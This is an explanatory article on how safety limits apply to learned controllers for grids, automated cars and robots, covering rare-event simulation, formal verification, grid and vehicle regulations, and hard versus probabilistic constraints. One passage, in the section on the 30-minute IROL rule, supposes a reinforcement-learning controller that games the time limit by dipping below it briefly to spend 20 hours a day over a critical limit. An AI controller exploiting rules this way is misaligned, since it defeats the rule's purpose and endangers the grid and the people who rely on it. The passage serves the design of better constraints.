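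$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}_i]$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a power line fails on one day in 10,000, and the controller then causes a blackout 1% of the time. The chance of a blackout is one in a million per day, so an ordinary simulation would need about three million days to produce three. If the line instead fails on half of all simulated days, 10,000 days contain about 5,000 line failures and 50 blackouts. Each blackout gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated daily probability is $50 \times 0.0002 / 10{,}000$, which is again one in a million.

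Another version, called *splitting*, suits cascades. It saves the simulation whenever the system gets one stage closer to disaster and starts many new runs from there. If a blackout requires four trips in a row, and each happens in one run out of 20 once the previous one has occurred, the probability of all four is $(1/20)^4$, or one in 160,000. Estimating each stage with 1,000 runs takes 4,000 runs in all. On a road, the stages could be a short gap, a hard brake and a collision.

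Both methods depend on someone supplying real-world probabilities. If the line in the example actually fails on one day in 1,000, the blackout is ten times as likely as estimated. The 13.4% collision rate in Yan and colleagues' tests with forced lane changes shows a weakness, but converting it into a crash rate for a real highway would require knowing how often real drivers cut in like that.

The simulator must also respond to the controller. In a replay of recorded traffic, other cars ignore what the robotaxi does, so if it brakes early, the car behind may drive straight through it. In *closed-loop* simulation, the other cars react. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation to search for rare events, but it can estimate how often they happen only as well as its simulated drivers imitate real ones.

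### Proving a property for every input

*Formal verification* replaces samples with a proof about a whole range of situations. Suppose a small neural network sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, from a measured distance $x$ between 0 and 2 metres:

$$u = 2\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$$

Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 3.5 m/s. Testing a thousand distances would leave infinitely many untested, but a verification program can calculate with the whole range at once. The first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between −1 and 4. This does not prove the limit, because 4 is above 3.5. The upper bound is too high because the calculation combines the highest first term with the lowest second term, which cannot occur for the same $x$.

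Splitting the range gives a tighter bound. From 0 to 1 m, the speed is at most 2 m/s. From 1 to 1.5 m, the first term is at most 3 and the second at least 0, so the speed is at most 3 m/s. From 1.5 to 2 m, the first term is at most 4 and the second at least 0.5, so the speed is at most 3.5 m/s. These three calculations cover every distance in the range and prove the limit. The true maximum is 3 m/s, and further splitting would bring the bound closer to it.

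A large network with many inputs can need an enormous number of splits. If the property is "never hits the wall" rather than just a limit on speed, the program must also follow the machine over many steps. Each step adds the uncertainty of the physical model, so the calculated range can grow until it includes a collision that could never happen. Verifying a small safety filter, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for their water tank, is often easier than verifying the policy it supervises.

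Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues recommend using formal tools to check grid controllers against rare but critical failures. For each possible line failure, a proof could cover every level of demand within a range, while random scenarios can only sample some of those levels. The proof would guarantee nothing outside that range. For example, the small robot's proof covers every reading from 0 to 2 m, but a faulty sensor that reports 3 m would make the network command 4 m/s.

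## Do engineering rules and laws demand zero violations?

Most engineering rules and laws do not demand zero violations. Some limits in the rules for grids, cars and machines must hold at every moment, but operators may exceed others for a set time, and many rules require only an acceptable level of remaining risk. Regulators wrote most of these rules without reinforcement learning in mind, but a learned controller on a real grid or road would have to satisfy them too.

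### Thirty minutes over a critical limit

Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits (IROLs) are the most critical operating limits on the North American grid. MRO, a regional reliability body, explains in *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs* that exceeding one may lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. Of all grid limits, IROLs therefore have the strongest case for a hard constraint.

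*Transmission Operations*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), allows an operator to exceed an IROL, but not continuously for longer than a period called $T_v$. *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US energy regulator FERC, quotes the definition of $T_v$, which depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. $T_v$ is the longest time that the limit can be exceeded before the risk "becomes greater than acceptable", and it is never more than 30 minutes.

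The three-line grid shows why operators need this time. If it loses a line while carrying 180 MW, its N-1 limit drops to 100 MW, so the load is suddenly 80 MW over the limit, although nobody made a mistake. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep the load at or below 100 MW from the start. After a second loss the N-1 limit would be zero, so a rule that had to hold after any number of failures would leave the city without power.

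The time limit keeps the risk small. If each of the two remaining lines fails once every two years on average, the chance that either fails in a given half-hour is about 1 in 17,500. If the system stayed over the limit for a whole year, the chance would be 63%.

Engineers once disagreed about when operators may use this time. NERC (2008) describes one reading in which operators could exceed an IROL in normal operation if they brought the flow back down within 30 minutes. FERC accepted the definition of $T_v$ on the understanding that operators may exceed the limit only briefly after a contingency, such as the sudden loss of a line, while they act to get back within it. NERC agreed with this stricter reading.

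The sentence that sets the standard's time limit does not mention a contingency, and a learning algorithm could exploit that gap. Suppose a controller acts every five minutes and earns more reward when more power flows. It could run over the limit for 25 minutes, drop below it for one step, and start again. It would then spend 20 hours a day over a critical limit without staying over it for more than 30 minutes at a time. The same standard also requires operators to start a plan to reduce any exceedance they find, so a human who did this would violate it. A designer who copied only the time limit into the training problem would leave that requirement out.

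A timed limit can be written as a hard constraint on a timer. Let $\tau_t$ be the time since the flow last satisfied the limit:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tau_t + \Delta t & \text{if the flow is over the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tau_t \le T_v \text{ for every } t$$

The controller has to observe the timer, because the same flow may be acceptable after five minutes and forbidden after thirty.

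*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* suggests modelling temporary exceedances of some voltage and line limits as cumulative constraints instead. Unlike the timer, a cumulative constraint doesn't distinguish several short exceedances from one long one. Under a budget of 60 minutes a day, twelve five-minute exceedances count the same as one lasting an hour, although only the hour-long one breaks a 30-minute limit. If the budget applies to the average day, a single exceedance can last even longer without violating the constraint.

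### How long a power plant must withstand high voltage

European voltage rules also combine a voltage level with a duration. The EU's network code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, applies mainly to newer plants. On the 400 kV network in continental Europe, these plants must be able to run without a time limit between 0.90 and 1.05 per unit, or 360 to 420 kV. Between 1.05 and 1.10 per unit, they must stay connected for a period the grid operator sets between 20 and 60 minutes. The code also allowed Spain to require operation without a time limit up to its own limit of 435 kV.

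$T_v$ is the longest time an operator may take to correct a problem, while the European code sets the shortest time a plant must be able to withstand one. If a plant trips as soon as the voltage passes 1.05, when it should be able to withstand that voltage for at least 20 minutes, the operator loses the time needed to bring the voltage down.

A voltage of 1.07 per unit therefore violates the normal range, but operators have time to correct it if the relays are set correctly. Above 1.10, this part of the code no longer requires plants to stay connected. A learned controller needs a penalty that reflects both the voltage level and its duration.

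### The competent and careful driver

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

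The binding regulation, numbered Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation becomes law at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News (2026) instead reported that it would take effect in about a month. In the United States, the template has no legal force by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it, or to give written notice of why it cannot.

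Both texts require the car to avoid collisions, obey traffic law and have a safe fallback. The proof that it meets these seemingly hard constraints is a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the authorities review. According to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which collects UN vehicle documents, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria.

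A collision does not automatically mean a car failed the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal to remove "collision" from the examples of such failures, because other road users cause some collisions and others are unavoidable, as when someone suddenly appears in the road.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), use a different comparison. They define an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose human-driven cars in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, and careful drivers have two. An automated car with three would not pose an unreasonable risk under the EU definition, but it would be less safe than a careful driver.

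That example represents the careful driver by a crash rate. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any method is better. A manufacturer could therefore compare behaviour in a particular situation instead of using a crash rate.

Whether an automated car's collision meets the standard of a careful human driver can depend on whether the comparison includes the car's speed before the hazard appeared. Suppose a child steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s². A human who takes a second to react has only 2 m left for braking and hits the child at 8.2 m/s. If the comparison covers only the reaction, an automated car that hit the child at 8 m/s would pass, even though one with a half-second delay would have stopped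 in 11.25 m. If the comparison also covers the earlier speed, the car may fail, because a careful driver near a school might have been going at 7 m/s and, with the same one-second reaction, would have stopped in about 10 m.

UK law reformers considered three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission noted an objection that all three were too low. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made the careful and competent driver the minimum standard for its safety principles.

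Because serious crashes are rare, regulators are also looking for earlier signs of danger. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible indicators on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for time to collision and 50% for guessing. Such indicators are useful for monitoring a fleet, but a hard limit on one would still let some dangerous situations through and stop some harmless ones.

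The UN texts do not settle how to treat a car driven by a single neural network. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group first identify the problems with these systems, such as the difficulty of tracing the cause of an accident, and then decide whether the systems need their own requirements.

### Robots and machines that change their behaviour

The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025 and incorporated the contact-force limits described earlier. The standard starts with a risk assessment, in which designers list the hazards, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of the resulting protections must work at all times.

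One such protection keeps a robot far enough from people to stop in time. In simplified form, the distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C$$

where $v_h$ is the speed of the person, $v_r$ the speed of the robot, $T_r$ its reaction time, $T_s$ its braking time, $B$ its braking distance and $C$ an allowance for sensor errors and reach. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a common design value, and a robot moving at 1 m/s that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 m. With an allowance of 0.2 m, the distance is $0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3$ m. The robot must start to stop when anyone comes closer than this. But someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in that half-second and reaches the robot before it has stopped.

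The circuit that stops the robot can also fail. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades such circuits by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At performance level d, a common requirement for robots, this must be below one in a million. A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year could therefore have up to four such failures a year between them. A failure hurts someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone finds the fault. Still, although the distance limit allows no exceptions, the hardware that enforces it has a permitted failure rate.

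The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the remaining risks and warn users about what is left. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including behaviour that comes from machine learning, manufacturers must also assess hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops in the ways they intend. The control system must not make such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

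The limit on movement allows no exceptions, so a robot that learns while working could explore only within a fixed boundary. An independent body must also assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. This requirement probably covers a filter that keeps learning when to stop for a person. It is less clear whether it covers a neural network that was trained before sale and no longer changes.

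### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes some AI systems as high-risk and requires their providers to reduce the risks until the providers judge the remaining risk acceptable. As passed in 2024, the high-risk category includes safety components used in managing the electricity supply and machinery safety components that need an independent assessment. The Act leaves most requirements for automated cars to vehicle law.

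A learned voltage controller may not count as a safety component under the Act. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A safety filter around the controller fits this description better, so the law could apply to the filter but not the controller.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 for electricity and 2 August 2027 for machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

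| Rule | Limit at every step | Timed exceedance | Acceptable risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American rule on IROLs | No | Up to 30 minutes | Used to set the time | In force |
| EU generator code | No | 20 to 60 minutes, at 1.05 to 1.10 per unit | No | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | No numerical limit on crashes | No | Compared with a careful driver | Open to objections until late January 2027 |
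| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | No numerical limit on crashes | No | Compared with a manually driven vehicle | In force |
| ISO 10218 | Distance or contact force, where used | No | Yes | Published in 2025, voluntary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Task and movement space | No | Reduced as far as possible | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

### The case for zero

Wagner and colleagues, who developed SB-TRPO, would find most of this table too permissive for catastrophic failures. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable" in truly safety-critical applications. In their view, researchers who use a limit above zero confuse what the machine must achieve with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Their example is Safety Gymnasium, where researchers often allow a cost of 25 per episode.

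Their argument is strongest for deaths and blackouts, but they also write that autonomous vehicles must never violate speed or distance limits in safety-critical zones. A car travelling 1 km/h too fast past a school has broken such a limit without causing a catastrophe. The IROL rule shows that engineers can tolerate a brief violation and still prevent the disaster it might lead to.

A rule can also treat every failure as unacceptable even if some are expected. Sweden's road safety policy since 1997, Vision Zero, aims for no deaths or serious injuries, although people still die on Swedish roads. Because drivers make mistakes, the policy is to design roads and vehicles so that those mistakes do not kill. Under such a policy, every death is a reason to change the system, even if the death rate is already low.

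### Hard and soft constraints

Many researchers sort constraints into hard and soft ones rather than give a single answer. The power-system review counts equipment limits, storage capacities, some voltage limits and some stability requirements as hard. It treats voltage at certain other points and the satisfaction of people charging electric cars as soft, because the aim is to get as close as possible to a target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls an action safe if the resulting state satisfies the operating constraints, especially the hard ones.

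The review's division between hard and soft constraints is less clear than it looks. Its hard constraints include the equations that balance power at each bus, which are laws of physics that no controller can violate. It also classes one voltage limit as soft because the researchers enforced it with a Lagrangian method, which cannot guarantee compliance. That classification depends on the algorithm, but a transformer's insulation fails at the same voltage whichever algorithm controls the grid, so the consequences of a violation should decide whether the limit is hard.

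Control theory offers a cleaner division. Kushwaha and Biron define a safe system as one that never enters an unsafe set, and their review also covers filters that combine this requirement with a goal. In a common form, the filter solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\; \|u-a\|^2 + w\,\delta^2$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $u$ the corrected one, and $\delta$ the amount by which the machine may fall short of its required progress. The weight $w$ puts a price on falling short. The safety condition has no such allowance. If a person stands between a robot and its shelf, the robot may deliver its part late, but it may not move too close to the person.

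Hard constraints work only if some action satisfies all of them. If a designer forbids a car from ever crossing a solid line and a fallen tree blocks its lane, the car cannot continue. A human driver would usually cross the line once the other lane was clear, because the line matters less than the collision it helps to prevent. The designer therefore has to rank the constraints as well as decide which ones are hard.

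### Why some risk always remains

The case for probabilistic limits builds on the earlier arithmetic on small failure rates. If every step carries the same independent probability $p$ of a catastrophe, the chance of surviving $n$ steps, $(1-p)^n$, tends to zero as $n$ grows, unless $p$ is zero. But $p$ cannot be zero if disturbances have no maximum size. On this view, a promise of absolute safety is false, and designers should state which probability they accept. The power-system review also warns that constraints satisfied in theory may fail in deployment, because simulations differ from real systems and demand is uncertain.

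One reply is that machines do not run forever. A grid controller that acts every five minutes for 20 years makes about 2.1 million decisions. To have a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe over those 20 years, its probability of causing one must be about 5 in 10 billion per decision. Even if failure is certain over infinite time, that does not justify a high risk in the next 20 years. But tests alone could not confirm such a low probability, because by the rule of three the controller would have to run for about 60,000 years without a catastrophe. A probabilistic limit can therefore be as hard to verify as a limit of zero.

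Real disturbances do have a maximum, because a power plant cannot lose more output than it produces. However, a designer may not know the maximum for the whole grid, or may find it too expensive to prepare for. Suppose changes in demand follow a bell curve and a safety filter can handle any change of up to five standard deviations. If each step lasts five minutes, larger changes occur in about 6 of every 10 million steps, which gives a 6% chance of at least one in a year. Preparing for six standard deviations lowers that chance to about 0.02% but needs a 20% wider margin. Extreme changes in real demand may be more common than a bell curve predicts.

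The filter in this example enforces a hard constraint for every disturbance up to a stated size, but there is some probability that a larger one occurs. Both sides could accept this, but they would still disagree about what the algorithm may do with the remaining probability. If it is an allowance for events that the designers could not prevent, there is no reason for the algorithm to use it up. If it is a budget in an expected-cost constraint, the algorithm can take extra risks whenever they earn more reward. Wagner and colleagues' objection applies fully only to the budget.

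### When caution causes harm

Reducing one risk to zero may increase another. A car that brakes for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it, a relay that trips too early can start a cascading failure, and a humanoid robot that cuts its motor power can fall on someone.

The UN regulation covers one form of this by forbidding unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that normal interaction, such as joining a road from a ramp or waiting to turn across traffic, is allowed even when others have to adapt their speed. The rule would be useless if every delay to another driver counted as a violation.

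Whether to brake hard for an uncertain object depends on both risks. Suppose braking would certainly save a person if one is there, and set the harm of hitting that person at 1. If braking causes a rear-end crash with probability $r$ and harm $k$, it reduces the expected harm when the probability $q$ of a person satisfies

$$q > r\,k$$

On a quiet street, braking might cause a crash one time in 1,000, with a tenth of the harm of hitting a person. The car should brake if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person is in its path. On a crowded motorway, where braking might cause a crash one time in 20 with half the harm of hitting a person, the threshold rises to 1 in 40. These figures are invented, but they show that braking can be right even when it might cause harm and a person is unlikely to be there.

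The safety constraint should also cover the rear-end crash, but when braking and not braking both carry some risk, no action satisfies a constraint of zero. A fallback is to minimize safety cost first and maximize reward second, as the exact version of SB-TRPO does. For a car, however, the lowest collision risk usually means staying parked. A grid has no similar option, since switching everything off is itself a blackout. People accept some risk in exchange for transport, which is why vehicle law uses a human driver for comparison.

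### Three cases

In the Iberian blackout, a goal of zero blackouts was clearly right, but operators could not use it to determine which voltage was safe. The first large trip happened while the grid voltage at Granada was below every official limit. A probabilistic limit calculated from the operators' model would have been no better, because that model left out the relays inside the plants. Sorting constraints by their consequences would have helped more, by making enough fast reactive reserve a hard requirement. The case also supports the warning about caution, since each relay that tripped earlier than the rules allowed made the next trip more likely. Timed limits of 20 or 30 minutes are useful only if the equipment stays connected for that long.

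In Tempe, Uber's one-second delay put smooth driving ahead of a person's life in the last moments when braking could still help. Ranking the pedestrian first or setting a goal of zero deaths would have ruled out the delay. A probabilistic rule would also have ruled it out unless the system was almost certain that the object was harmless, and the system kept changing its classification of the object.

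Braking earlier would also have caused little disruption. When the classification began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before the impact, the car was about 75 m away. From 20 m/s, it could have stopped in about 67 m by braking at 3 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop. The conflict between safety and avoiding false alarms became severe largely because the system waited.

Zero violations would be the wrong target for the soccer robots that broke their knee gears. A broken gear in a small laboratory robot costs money to repair, and the owner can decide how many repairs good play is worth. A penalty so high that the robot never kicked would defeat the robot's purpose. But if a child put a hand near the robot's foot, the owner could no longer make that choice alone. The robot would then have to obey a limit on contact force, even if that meant it stopped playing.
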